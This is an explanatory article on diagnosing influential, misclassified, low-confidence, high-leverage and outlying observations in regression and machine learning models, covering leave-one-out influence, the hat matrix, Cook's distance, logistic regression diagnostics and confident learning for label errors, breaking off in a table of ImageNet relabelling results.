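# Finding and diagnosing influential, misclassified, low-confidence, high-leverage and outlying observations in machine learning models

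## What makes an observation unusual, and what makes it influential

A machine learning model is a rule that a computer works out from recorded cases and then applies to new ones. Most individual cases reveal little about the model, because the rule would be nearly the same without any one of them. The few that reveal more include cases the model gets wrong, cases where it gives no answer a high probability, cases unlike anything else in the data, and cases whose removal would noticeably change the model. Methods for finding these cases began in statistics, with lines fitted to small tables of numbers, and researchers have since extended them to large neural networks.

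Concern about influential observations began with least squares, the usual way of fitting a line. Cook and Weisberg, in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, warned that a fitted model may reflect the peculiarities of a few cases more than the overall relationships in the data. The lecture notes *Unusual and Influential Data* give an example using the measured and self-reported weights of 183 people who exercised regularly. In the fitted model, each extra measured kilogram went with 0.99 extra reported kilograms for men but only about 0.27 for women, as if light women overstated their weight and heavy women understated it. This whole effect came from one woman, whose measured weight was wrongly recorded as 166 kg. Correcting her entry raises the women's figure to 0.93.

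### Fitting a model to ten incomes

An observation is one row, image or text in a data set. In a bank's data, an observation might be one past borrower, with features (income, debts) and a label or recorded value (whether the borrower repaid). The computer fits the model to the training observations. The analyst holds back the test observations to see how well the model does on cases not used to fit it.

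Fitting a model means choosing its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A line has two, a slope and an intercept, while a large neural network has billions. The choice depends on a loss, which measures how far a prediction is from the recorded value. The loss lesson in Google's *Linear regression* compares the two common kinds. An error of two units gives twice the absolute loss of an error of one unit, and four times the squared loss.

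The smallest possible model has one parameter and predicts the same number for everybody. Suppose, following an example in the textbook chapter *Influential Instances*, that somebody asks ten people in the street what they earn, and the answers, in thousands, are 22, 25, 28, 30, 32, 34, 37, 41, 46 and 405. *Constant Model, Loss, and Transformations*, part of the course notes for the university course Data 100, derives that the mean has the lowest average squared loss and the median has the lowest average absolute loss. So the mean (70) and the median (33) are both fitted models, and they differ only in the loss used to fit them.

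A computer usually reaches such a minimum by gradient descent. The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how fast it rises or falls as a parameter changes. The gradient-descent lesson in Google's *Linear regression* describes the loop: compute the loss, find the direction that lowers it, move the parameters slightly in that direction, and repeat until the loss stops falling.

If the guess starts at 50, the nine ordinary incomes together contribute +31 to the gradient of the average squared loss, and the income of 405 contributes −71. The total is −40, so raising the guess lowers the loss, and the guess rises towards 70, away from nine of the ten incomes. Under absolute loss, each income's contribution to the gradient has the same size, however far it is from the guess. Nine people earn less than 50 and one earns more, so the guess falls until as many incomes are above it as below.

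Removing the person on 405 and refitting lowers the mean from 70 to 32.8 but the median only from 33 to 32. This method, called leave-one-out, is the direct way to measure influence. An observation's influence is the change that removing it produces in whatever output the analyst has chosen.

Removing a person shifts the mean by one ninth of the gap between that person's income and the mean, so removing the person on 405 shifts it by 37 and removing the person on 22 shifts it by about 5. Removing any one of the ten shifts the median by exactly 1, up or down. The person on 405 is still just as far from the others, but has no more influence on the median than the person on 34, because influence, unlike distance, depends on the fitting procedure as well as the data.

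Multiplying the top income by ten raises the mean to 434.5 and leaves the median unchanged. The mean has no upper limit as that income grows. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in their survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, that one bad training observation can shift a least-squares fit arbitrarily far, whereas a regression that minimises the median squared error can withstand bad data until about half the observations are bad. The mean is still better for some purposes, such as estimating the city's total taxable income, where the 405 must count in full.

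### Five kinds of observation in one loan model

A hypothetical bank fits a model to 10,000 past loans. The fitting procedure sorts borrowers into groups by their features, and the model's probability that a new applicant will repay is the share of borrowers in the matching group who repaid. (This prediction is again a mean, with repaid loans counted as ones and the rest as zeros.) The five borrowers below are from the training data, and their figures are invented.

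| Borrower | Size of group | Probability of repaying | Own record | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, ordinary income and debts | 1,500 | 0.90 | defaulted | misclassified |
| Ben, ordinary income and debts | 900 | 0.52 | repaid | low-confidence |
| Carla, forty times the typical income | 2,000 | 0.99 | repaid | outlying |
| Dev, ordinary figures, rare combination | 2 | 1.00 | repaid | high-leverage |
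| Eve, ordinary income and debts | 2,000 | 0.95 | repaid | influential |

Ana is misclassified because the predicted class differs from her recorded label. Either the prediction or the label could be wrong, but here perhaps neither is, since one in ten borrowers like her defaults, and she did. Removing her from the data changes her group's probability of default by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

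The model classified Ben's case correctly, but only narrowly. An observation is low-confidence when the model assigns no class a high probability, regardless of the true label.

Carla is an outlier in her features because her income is far from everyone else's. She still shares a group with 1,999 others, so her record is one of many behind her prediction, which fits her well. An observation can also be an outlier because its recorded value is unusual given its features, so it helps to specify which sense is meant. In Google's example, an 8,000-pound car is an outlier in the first sense because few cars weigh that much. A 3,000-pound car that gets 40 miles per gallon has an ordinary weight and mileage, but it is an outlier in the second sense because a model would predict about 20 miles per gallon for that weight.

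Leverage is how strongly an observation's own recorded value affects the model's prediction for it. Dev's group has one other member, and both repaid, so his predicted probability of repayment is 1.00. If Dev had defaulted, it would have been 0.50, so half of the prediction depends on his own record. Removing him would still leave the prediction at 1.00, because the other member also repaid.

Eve's record is ordinary, but it can still be influential. Suppose the procedure could divide borrowers first by income or first by debts, the two options were almost tied, and including her record changed which one it chose. Without her record, the groups would form differently and hundreds of predictions would change.

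Something close to Eve's case happens in practice. In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) trained small neural networks on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, as a stand-in for creditworthiness. One network predicted, with a confidence of 0.87, that a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a degree earned more than that. After they removed one training observation, a 39-year-old man in the service industry who had left school after 11th grade, and retrained, the new network predicted that she did not. Nothing in the man's record connects him to the woman. In all, 603 predictions changed, about 2% of the data set. Across most of their data sets, a substantial share of the predictions that changed in this way had a confidence above 0.9, so high confidence does not show that a prediction would survive a small change in the training data.

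The five kinds are separate ideas, but they aren't unrelated. Penn State's *Influential Points*, a lesson in regression, starts from 20 points near a line of slope 5.12 and adds one more, in three different ways:

- A point well off the line, but in the middle of the feature's range, leaves the slope at 5.04.
- A point far out along the feature's range, but close to the line, leaves it at 4.93.
- A point both far out and off the line drags it down to 3.32.

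*Unusual and Influential Data* gives the rule of thumb that influence on the coefficients is leverage times discrepancy, so an observation needs both to do real damage. Discrepancy is how far the recorded value departs from what the other points suggest. In linear regression, leverage depends only on the features and measures their distance from the average, so a high-leverage observation always has features that are unusual in some way, though its recorded value may be ordinary. In *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023) derived a similar product for a much wider class of models, including neural networks. In their estimates, a model's sensitivity to a training observation depends on its error on that observation multiplied by the variance of its prediction there. An observation can therefore have a large influence without either factor being extreme.

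The Penn State cases also show that whether a point is influential depends on which output you measure. The point off the line in the middle barely moved the slope, and the lesson calls it not influential. But it nearly doubled the slope's standard error, from 0.20 to 0.36, so it is influential for someone who cares about the width of the confidence interval.

### Two questions about a model

Test data are the main place to find observations that the model handles badly. A flexible model can fit its training observations closely, including those with wrong labels, so its training errors tend to understate its errors on other data. Misclassified and low-confidence observations are direct examples of poor performance, and outliers help show where the model had few similar cases to learn from.

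Leverage and influence concern which observations shaped the fitted model. Only training observations can have shaped it, because test observations are not used in fitting.

Explaining what makes an observation influential means looking at a model in an unusual way, because most explanations of a prediction hold the model fixed and vary its input. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the common approach feature attribution and distinguish it from data attribution, which traces an output back to the training observations behind it. If a bank refuses someone a loan, feature attribution might show that the model would have approved it had the applicant's debts been 5,000 lower. Data attribution might show that the model would have approved the same application had one earlier borrower's record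 been missing from the training data. The applicant can try to reduce the debts, but only the bank can do anything about the record.

To measure an observation's influence, we treat the model as a function of its training data, so removing an observation can change the model. The direct method is to fit the model with and without the observation and compare the results, but this is slow. *Influential Instances* gives the example of a model that takes a day to train on 1,000 observations, where removing each one in turn would take almost three years. Influence functions avoid this refitting by estimating the effect of a removal from derivatives of the loss.

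Even with exact refitting, an observation's influence depends on how influence is defined. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define it by the behaviour measured, the change made to the training observation, and the process that produces the new model. They tested this on a simple classifier of clothing images, where they could compute the effects exactly. The ranking of training images changed when they measured the classifier's raw score for a class instead of its loss, and again when they gave an image extra weight instead of deleting it. Two methods that disagree about the most influential observation may therefore both be correct, because they may be measuring different effects.

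Training a neural network usually starts from random parameters, so two networks fitted to identical data will differ somewhat, and in a single before-and-after comparison that difference can look like influence. Black and Fredrikson gave both networks the same starting parameters and switched off other sources of randomness, so removing the census worker did flip the woman's prediction for that starting point. Single removals still changed predictions when they varied the starting point, but this doesn't establish that removing the same man would flip the same woman's prediction every time. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the random seed alone can significantly alter an observation's influence. It is safer to repeat the removal under several seeds and check whether the change is large compared with the ordinary spread between fits on the full data.

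### The order of work

The best place to start examining a model is its errors, which can be found with one fitted model and a list of its predictions. Low-confidence and outlying observations come next. They are nearly as easy to find, and they can reveal problems in new data that nobody has labelled yet. Influence takes more work to measure, because it requires either refitting the model or using a formula whose accuracy somebody has to check. Groups come after single observations, because removing one of two near-duplicates can change little even when removing both may change a great deal. The next step is to find what the flagged observations have in common, so that a list of odd cases can be turned into a description of a weak spot in the model.

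The last step is to correct the problem and refit the model to see whether the correction helped. Deleting every flagged observation is a poor way to correct it. *Unusual and Influential Data* describes a regression of the prestige of 45 American occupations in 1950 on their income and education. Ministers had far more prestige than their income and education would predict. Deleting them along with railroad conductors raises the coefficient on income from 0.60 to 0.87, and the fit looks better. But the ministers' figures were recorded correctly, and the model was missing a variable for whatever else earns ministers respect.

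## Leverage, residuals and deletion in linear and logistic regression

In a least-squares regression, an observation's leverage and residual (the recorded value minus the prediction) determine exactly how removing it would change the fit. Both come from the original fit, so there is no need to refit the model. The mean of ten incomes is the simplest case. Each income has a leverage of 0.1, because raising anyone's income by 10 raises the mean by 1. Removing a person shifts the mean by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, of that person's residual.

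Fitting a line, unlike fitting a mean, gives observations different leverage, and the observation with the most influence may have one of the smallest residuals. For example, if five observations have feature values x of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 and recorded values y of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, least squares gives the line 1.4 + 0.4x.

| x | y | Prediction | Residual | Leverage | Studentized residual | Error when left out | Cook's distance | Slope without it |
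|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0.38 | −1.24 | −1.29 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.28 | −0.29 | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.4 | −0.4 | 0.92 | −1.73 | −5.00 | 17.25 | 1.00 |

The observation at x = 4 has the largest residual, but removing it leaves the slope at exactly 0.40. Removing the observation at x = 10, whose residual is less than half as large, raises the slope to 1.00. Someone who looked only at the residuals would investigate the observation at x = 4 and could miss the effect of the one at x = 10.

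### The hat matrix

Each prediction from a least-squares fit is a weighted sum of all the recorded values, and the weights depend only on the features. To compute them, put the features in a table X with one row per observation, plus a column of ones for the intercept. The weights are the entries of the matrix

H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

where Xᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and ⁻¹ stands for the matrix inverse, the counterpart of division. Statisticians call H the hat matrix because multiplying it by y gives the predictions, which they write as ŷ ("y-hat").

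In the example, all five entries in the row of H for x = 4 are 0.2. The mean of the x values is 4, so the prediction there is the mean of y, which is 3. The row for x = 10 contains −0.16, −0.04, 0.08, 0.20 and 0.92. Multiplying these by the y values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and adding the products gives the prediction of 5.4, of which 4.6 comes from the observation's own y value.

An observation's leverage, h, is its weight in its own prediction, so the leverages are the diagonal entries of H. If the last observation's recorded value rose by 1, its prediction would rise by 0.92. With a single feature, leverage equals 1/n plus the observation's squared distance from the average x, divided by the sum of these squared distances over all observations. For the last observation this is 1/5 + 36/50 = 0.92.

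The leverages always add up to the number of coefficients, p (Carnegie Mellon University, *Outliers and Influential Points*, 2015), so the average leverage is p/n. Here p is 2 and the average is 0.4, but one observation has a leverage of 0.92. Welsch and Kuh discussed this arrangement, a cluster of points and a single distant one, in *Linear Regression Diagnostics* (1977), and remarked that such a data set might effectively contain two data points, however many rows it has.

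With several features, leverage also depends on the direction in which an observation lies from the average. Suppose a lender has 100 past borrowers, and their incomes and debts have a correlation of 0.9. A borrower who is two standard deviations above average in both has a leverage of about 0.05. A borrower who is two standard deviations above average in income and two below in debts has a leverage of about 0.81, though neither figure is more extreme than the first borrower's. The same distance from the average gives more leverage in a direction in which the data vary little. Checking the features one column at a time will therefore miss some high-leverage observations, and Welsch and Kuh offered their diagnostics partly for this reason.

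### Putting residuals on one scale

The residual at x = 10 is small because the line tilts towards that observation. In the usual model, every recorded value has random error with the same variance, σ², but a residual's variance is σ²(1 − h), where h is the observation's leverage. The typical residual is 89% of the typical error at a leverage of 0.20, and only 28% at 0.92.

Dividing by the expected size makes residuals comparable. The studentized residual is

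r = e / (s√(1 − h))

where e is the residual and s is the estimate of σ from the fit, 0.82 in the example. On this scale, the last observation has the largest value, −1.73, and the one at x = 4 has 1.37.

In this version, a badly wrong observation still inflates s, which makes the observation look more normal. Estimating s from a fit without the observation fixes this. Carnegie Mellon University's notes list several names for the result, including externally studentized and jackknife residual, and warn that some people reserve "studentized" for it and call the first version "standardized". In R, `rstandard` computes the first version and `rstudent` computes the second. The external version raises the value at x = 4 from 1.37 to 1.83. At x = 10 it is infinite, because the other four observations lie exactly on a line and so s is zero, which would be very rare in real data.

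If the errors are normally distributed, the externally studentized residual follows a t distribution, so it can be used to test whether a recorded value is surprising. Testing every row requires a stricter threshold, because a 5% test on 1,000 flawless observations will flag about 50 of them. Carnegie Mellon University's notes suggest dividing the 5% by the number of observations. Leverage has no comparable test, because regression assumes nothing about how the features are distributed.

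### Deletion without refitting

Suppose the last recorded value had been 10 instead of 5. All five points would then lie on the line y = x, and the fit to all five would match the fit to the first four. Because the last point has leverage 0.92, lowering its value from 10 back to 5 lowers its prediction by 0.92 × 5 = 4.6, from 10 to 5.4. The line fitted to all five points therefore misses the recorded value by only 0.4, while the line fitted to the first four misses it by 5.

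The same argument works for any observation in any least-squares regression. The residual is the leave-one-out error multiplied by 1 − h, so the leave-one-out error is

e / (1 − h)

For the last observation this is −0.4 / 0.08 = −5. Because the identity is exact, one fit gives the leave-one-out error of every row. Dividing by 1 − h matters most where leverage is high. An influence function leaves out that division, so it would miss most of this observation's effect.

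The leave-one-out errors are also a better guide than the residuals to how the model would do on new data. In the example, the squared residuals add up to 2.0 and the squared leave-one-out errors add up to 28.6. The last observation contributes 25 of that 28.6.

A similar formula gives the change in each coefficient. With one feature, an observation's effect on the slope is its leave-one-out error times its distance from the average x, divided by the sum of squared distances. For the last observation that is −5 × 6/50 = −0.6, so including it lowers the slope from 1.0 to 0.4. The observation at x = 4 is exactly at the average, so including it doesn't change the slope, regardless of its recorded value.

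It does affect the precision, as Penn State's point in the middle of the range does. Removing it lowers the whole line by 0.25 and cuts the slope's standard error from 0.115 to 0.087.

### Cook's distance, DFFITS and DFBETAS

Deleting an observation changes every prediction. To summarize these changes in a single number, *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) proposed adding up the squared changes in all n predictions and dividing by ps². Deleting the last of the five observations changes the predictions from 1.8, 2.2, 2.6, 3.0 and 5.4 to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The squared changes add up to 23, and dividing by ps² = 2 × 0.667 gives 17.25.

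No refitting is necessary here either, because Cook's distance also equals

D = (r² / p) × h / (1 − h)

This is the exact form of the previous section's rule of thumb that influence is leverage times discrepancy. For the last observation, r² is 3 and h/(1 − h) is 11.5. For the observation at x = 4, r² is 1.875, h/(1 − h) is 0.25, and the distance is 0.23.

Cook interpreted D using confidence regions. A confidence region for a line is a set of intercept and slope pairs centred on the fitted pair, and a 95% region is larger than a 50% region. Deleting an observation moves the fitted pair, and D measures how large a region must be to reach the new pair. In the five-point data, deleting the last observation moves the pair to the edge of a 98% region, and deleting the one at x = 4 moves it to the edge of a 20% region. Cook wanted the pair to stay well inside about a 10% region after each deletion,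 which is hard to achieve with five observations.

Because D is a product, different combinations of residual and leverage can give the same value. Cook described four observations with the same distance, whose studentized residuals were 1, 1.73, 3 and 5.20 and whose leverages were 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. In a model with three coefficients and 27 observations, removing any one of them would move the estimate to the edge of the 95% region. But only the two with the larger residuals could be rejected as outliers in their recorded values. For the other two, the analyst would examine why their features give them so much weight.

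Checking residuals and leverage separately for extreme values can also miss the most influential observation. Cook applied the distance to a well-known data set that relates US employment from 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables. The year 1956 has the largest studentized residual and 1962 has the highest leverage, but 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, has the largest Cook's distance because its residual and leverage are both high.

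DFFITS and DFBETAS divide the effect of a deletion into narrower questions. DFFITS is the change in the observation's own prediction, in units of that prediction's standard error:

DFFITS = t√(h / (1 − h))

where t is the externally studentized residual. It is close to a square root of Cook's distance, but it has a sign and uses the estimate of s from the fit without the observation. DFBETAS is the change in one coefficient, in units of that coefficient's standard error, so each observation has one value per coefficient. An economist who cares only about the effect of education on wages should look at the DFBETAS for education, since an observation may shift the intercept a great deal and that coefficient hardly at all.

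Cook showed that deleting an observation changes its own prediction at least as much, measured in standard errors, as it changes any other prediction or any coefficient. So if an observation's DFFITS is small, all its DFBETAS are small too and don't need to be checked.

These numbers can't be used to determine whether anything is wrong with an influential observation, or what. In the five-point data, the last y may be a typing error for 10. Or y may rise more slowly beyond x = 4, in which case the straight line is the wrong model and the last observation is the only evidence of that. Another observation near x = 7 would help to decide between these explanations, but further analysis of the same five observations would not. Welsch and Kuh similarly noted that researchers use experiments to look for the crucial case that decides between theories, and that in data that nobody designed, such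 a case will appear as a high-leverage observation. They thought it worth knowing how much the estimates depend on that observation, even when it is valuable.

### Cutoffs are conventions

Textbooks and software supply a customary cutoff for each measure:

| Measure | What it answers | Customary cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | How strongly does the recorded value pull its own prediction? | 2p/n |
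| Externally studentized residual | Is the recorded value surprising, given the other observations? | 2 in either direction |
| Cook's distance | How far do all the predictions move without it? | 4/n, or 1 |
| DFFITS | How far does its own prediction move? | 2√(p/n), or 2 |
| DFBETAS | How far does one coefficient move? | 2/√n, or 2 |

The cutoff for leverage is twice the average. Most of the other cutoffs are the values that the formulas above give for an observation with average leverage and a studentized residual of 2. In a large data set, these are about 2√(p/n) for DFFITS and 4/n for Cook's distance. These cutoffs shrink as the data set grows, so a large data set with nothing wrong with it will always have a fair number of observations above them.

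For a line fitted to 1,000 observations, the alternative cutoffs for Cook's distance differ by a factor of up to 250. The 4/n rule in the online chapter *Well that's weird* gives 0.004, Cook's 10% region corresponds to about 0.105, and Pomona College's reference table for regression students gives 1. Carnegie Mellon University's notes call the 10% arbitrary and add that comparing the distance with this cutoff is not really a hypothesis test.

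In small data sets, some cutoffs can never flag an observation. Some textbooks use 3p/n for leverage, which would be 1.2 in the five-point data, but leverage cannot exceed 1. The internally studentized residual cannot exceed √(n − p), which is 1.73 here, so a cutoff of 2 would flag nothing, even though the last observation's residual is at that maximum.

The SAS manual's *Influence Diagnostics* uses the measures together to examine a curve fitted to the US population in the 19 censuses from 1790 to 1970. The censuses of 1790 and 1970 are at the two ends of the range and have the same leverage, 0.39, above the cutoff of 0.32. Only 1970 has much influence, with a DFFITS of 1.58. The DFFITS for 1790 is only −0.39 because the curve would pass close to the 1790 figure even if that census were left out. The populations of 1940 and 1950 are 6 to 7 million below the curve and have externally studentized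 residuals of −3.18 and −2.84.

SAS advises looking at 1940, 1950 and 1970 first. It counts all three as having residuals above 2, although the value for 1970 is 1.995. That difference is too small to matter, and an analyst would lose little by ignoring the cutoffs and working down a ranked list until the observations stop being interesting.

Carnegie Mellon University's notes apply these diagnostics to a regression of economic mobility in US communities on the share of workers with short commutes. Nine of the ten largest externally studentized residuals belong to small places in the Dakotas and Montana, where mobility is far higher than the line predicts. The tenth is Nome, Alaska, where it is far lower. Ranking by Cook's distance instead brings in two more Alaskan towns, Kotzebue and Bethel, which have high leverage because nearly everyone there has a short commute. The locations of the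 flagged places are more informative than any of their scores, because two regions depart from the line in opposite directions and the model is therefore probably missing something regional. These measures can also miss such clusters, since neighbouring observations can mask one another when they are deleted one at a time.

### How many measures an analyst needs

By the mid-1980s statisticians had proposed so many measures that Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, called the number bewildering. They worked out how the measures are related and concluded that three of them, with some graphical displays, can give a complete picture of both outliers and overly influential points. Their later book, *Sensitivity Analysis In Linear Regression* (1988), includes measures based on residuals, on the remoteness of an observation,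 and on its effect on some or all of the coefficients, and covers four versions of Cook's distance.

A few measures can be enough because nearly all the measures for a single observation combine its leverage and its studentized residual. The chosen set should still let the analyst see both. In 1977 Cook asked for regression programs to print the studentized residual, the ratio h/(1 − h) and D. The set in Carnegie Mellon University's notes is nearly the same, with leverage itself in place of the ratio. With all three measures, an analyst can see whether an observation is influential and whether that comes from its leverage, its residual or both.

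Jensen and Ramirez (2001) took the reduction further in *Bringing Order to Outlier Diagnostics in Regression Models*. They showed that all the measures give the same p-value when used to test whether a single observation is an outlier, provided each is compared with its own correct distribution. In one of their examples, which has 31 observations, row 31 has a larger Cook-type distance than row 28 (3.58 against 2.95), but row 28 has the smaller p-value (0.011 against 0.019). This is because more of row 31's distance comes from leverage, which the correct distribution accounts for.

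This equivalence is a good reason not to count agreement between several measures as independent evidence. But the studentized residual isn't enough on its own, because the p-value only tests whether a recorded value is surprising. Finding out how far the predictions moved still requires a measure that includes leverage. Jensen and Ramirez also found that these tests tend to have little power at high-leverage observations, where errors are hardest to see and do the most damage.

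### Logistic regression

Logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, P. Fitting chooses the coefficients that make the recorded labels most probable. *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (Pregibon, 1981) warned that such a fit is extremely sensitive to outlying labels and extreme features, and extended the diagnostics for linear regression to cover it.

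The extension is possible because a computer can fit a logistic regression as a series of weighted least-squares regressions, in which each observation has the weight P(1 − P). The last regression in the series has a hat matrix, and its diagonal gives the leverages:

h = P(1 − P) × xᵀ(XᵀWX)⁻¹x

Here x is the observation's row of features and W holds all the weights. The second factor grows with distance, as in linear regression, but the first shrinks as the prediction becomes more certain, from 0.25 when P is 0.5 to 0.09 when P is 0.9 and about 0.01 when P is 0.99.

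Suppose a lender has records of 22 past borrowers, each with a single feature x. Three of the ten borrowers at x = −1 repaid, as did seven of the ten at x = 1. One borrower at −10 defaulted, and one at 10 repaid. In a linear regression on x, the borrowers at −10 and 10 would each have a leverage of 0.50, ten times that of any other borrower. The logistic regression has a slope of 0.85 and gives the borrower at 10 a 0.9998 probability of repaying. That borrower's leverage is 0.005, one twentieth of the leverage of a borrower at 1. A small change in the slope barely alters a prediction so close to certain, so the borrower's record has little effect on the slope.

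Low leverage in logistic regression therefore does not prove that an observation has ordinary features. According to SAS's *Regression Diagnostics*, leverage is no longer a good indicator of distance when the predicted probability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.9. Measuring distance in the features directly is a better way to find feature outliers.

An observation with low leverage can also change the fit greatly if its label is wrong. Changing the label of the borrower at 10 from repaid to defaulted and refitting the model lowers the slope from 0.85 to 0.08 and the predicted probability of repaying for the borrowers at 1 from 0.70 to 0.47. The changed borrower's leverage rises about a hundredfold, from 0.005 to 0.52, because the model's predicted probability for that borrower is no longer close to 1. In linear regression, changing a recorded outcome never changes leverage.

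The wrong label is also hard to see in the residuals. The Pearson residual, the simplest of several kinds used in logistic regression, is the label (1 or 0) minus P, divided by √(P(1 − P)). A model fitted to the other 21 borrowers would give the changed borrower a Pearson residual of about −69. The model fitted to all 22 has moved so far towards the wrong label that it gives the borrower a probability of 0.64 and a Pearson residual of only −1.3. The fit to the five-point data moved towards the observation at x = 10 in the same way.

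Pregibon's counterpart of Cook's distance does find the changed borrower. The version that SAS calls C is the squared Pearson residual times h/(1 − h)². It is 3.9 for the changed borrower, 0.6 for the borrower at −10, and below 0.08 for all the others. Pregibon stressed that such diagnostics need almost no extra computation, since they use only quantities already available from the fitting procedure.

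In logistic regression, the deletion formulas are no longer exact. Pregibon's method estimates the fit without an observation by taking one step of the fitting procedure from the full fit. For the changed borrower, the one-step formula estimates that removal would raise the slope from 0.08 to 0.35, but an actual refit raises it to 0.85. The formula identified the right observation but gave only about a third of its effect.

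Customary cutoffs are even less useful here than in linear regression. SAS gives none for these statistics because their distributions are generally unknown. It recommends plotting each statistic against the row number and looking for values that stand out. Pregibon's example had only 39 observations, so each one is visible in a plot. With 100,000 rows, it is more practical to rank the observations by C and refit the model with each of the top few left out in turn, which usually takes seconds for a logistic regression.

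## Misclassified observations: wrong label, ambiguous case or model error

When a classifier's prediction differs from an observation's recorded label, the label may be wrong, the model may be wrong, or the case may be ambiguous, with several labels that fit or none. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and found 1,892 for which no classifier predicted the recorded label. Guo compared these labels with a careful relabelling by people, who had reached a decision on 1,833 of the photographs. Of those 1,833, 61% had a wrong label, 26% had a correct label but also showed objects from other classes, and only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the classifiers named.

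A wrong label needs correcting, and an ambiguous case needs a longer list of accepted answers or removal from the test. Only a model error is evidence of a weakness in the model. When the label records an outcome, the prediction and the label can also disagree by chance, as with Ana's default.

### Collecting and reviewing the disagreements

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Predict every observation with a model that did not train on it.
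2. List the observations whose prediction and label disagree.
3. Rank the list with the most suspicious labels first, because it is usually too long to review in full.
4. Have people review the top of the list and sort the cases into label errors, ambiguous cases and model errors.

A test set already meets the first condition. For training data, analysts use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, four parts, train a model on three, predict the fourth, and repeat until every observation has a prediction from a model trained without it.

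Without this step the list may be nearly empty, because a flexible model eventually learns its wrong labels too. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained a network on the noisiest set of human labels for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. In their sample of the training data, 39.4% of the labels were wrong. The network's predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the labels after two passes through the data, but with only 0.6% after 40 passes.

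### Confident learning with eight pictures

Flagging every observation whose label disagrees with the model's prediction assumes that the model's probabilities are equally trustworthy for every class. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) instead uses a counting rule with a separate threshold for each class. The method needs only the recorded labels and predicted probabilities from models that were not trained on the observations being checked.

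Suppose four pictures have the label cat and four have the label dog.

| Picture | Label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | cat |
| 2 | cat | 0.8 | 0.2 | cat |
| 3 | cat | 0.7 | 0.3 | cat |
| 4 | cat | 0.2 | 0.8 | dog |
| 5 | dog | 0.1 | 0.9 | dog |
| 6 | dog | 0.2 | 0.8 | dog |
| 7 | dog | 0.4 | 0.6 | not counted |
| 8 | dog | 0.7 | 0.3 | cat |

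The threshold for cat is the average probability of cat among the pictures labelled cat: (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.2)/4 = 0.65. For dog it is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3)/4, which is also 0.65. A picture then counts towards a class if its probability for that class reaches the class's threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, it counts only towards the most probable of those classes.

Picture 4 is labelled cat but counts as a dog, and picture 8 is labelled dog but counts as a cat, so the method flags both. Picture 7 reaches neither threshold. The model predicts dog for it, which matches the label, but with less confidence than is typical for dogs. The method leaves such pictures out of the count, which keeps blurred images, or images of something else, from distorting it.

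The counts also give an estimate of how many labels are wrong. One of the four counted pictures labelled cat looks like a dog, and one of the three labelled dog looks like a cat. Applying these shares to all four pictures with each label gives 1 + 1.33 = 2.33 wrong labels, or 29% of the eight. Northcutt and colleagues suggest ranking the flagged pictures by the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other label. The difference is −0.6 for picture 4 and −0.4 for picture 8, so a reviewer would start with picture 4.

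In this example, plain disagreement would flag the same two pictures. The results differ when the model is more confident about one class than another. If the thresholds were 0.9 for cat and 0.35 for dog, a picture labelled cat with probabilities of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog would count as a dog, because only the dog probability reaches its threshold. Plain disagreement would not flag this picture, because the model still predicts cat.

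Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if the errors in the predicted probabilities stay within limits and the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true class. Under the second condition, annotators may confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs, but they must be equally likely to mislabel each leopard image as a jaguar. Real annotators probably make more mistakes on blurred images, which would violate this condition.

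Models tend to give rare classes too little probability, so detectors that rank observations by raw probability can flag too many from those classes. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) tested four detectors on 19 text and tabular data sets, and the detectors flagged a disproportionate number of observations from the rarer classes. Calibrating the model first, which means adjusting its probabilities to match observed frequencies, removed the imbalance. In a collection of text messages that were 90% legitimate, the five messages that one uncalibrated detector ranked most suspicious were all labelled spam, and three of those labels were correct. After calibration, the top five included two adverts for a Nokia phone that were labelled legitimate. Calibration started to help with only a few dozen held-out observations.

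### Ten test sets in 2021

Test labels can be wrong too, although researchers long treated them as correct, even when they knew that training labels were not. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag likely label errors in the test sets of ten well-known image, text and audio data sets, then paid crowd workers to check the flagged labels. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the test labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.12% for the sketches of QuickDraw.

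Of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the method flagged 5,440. Five workers looked at each one and chose between the recorded label, the label that the model suggested, both and neither. For 2,916 images, fewer than three of the five accepted the recorded label. The workers' majority verdicts on those images were:

| Verdict | Images |
|---|---|
| The suggested label is right | 1,428 |
| Both labels fit | 597 |
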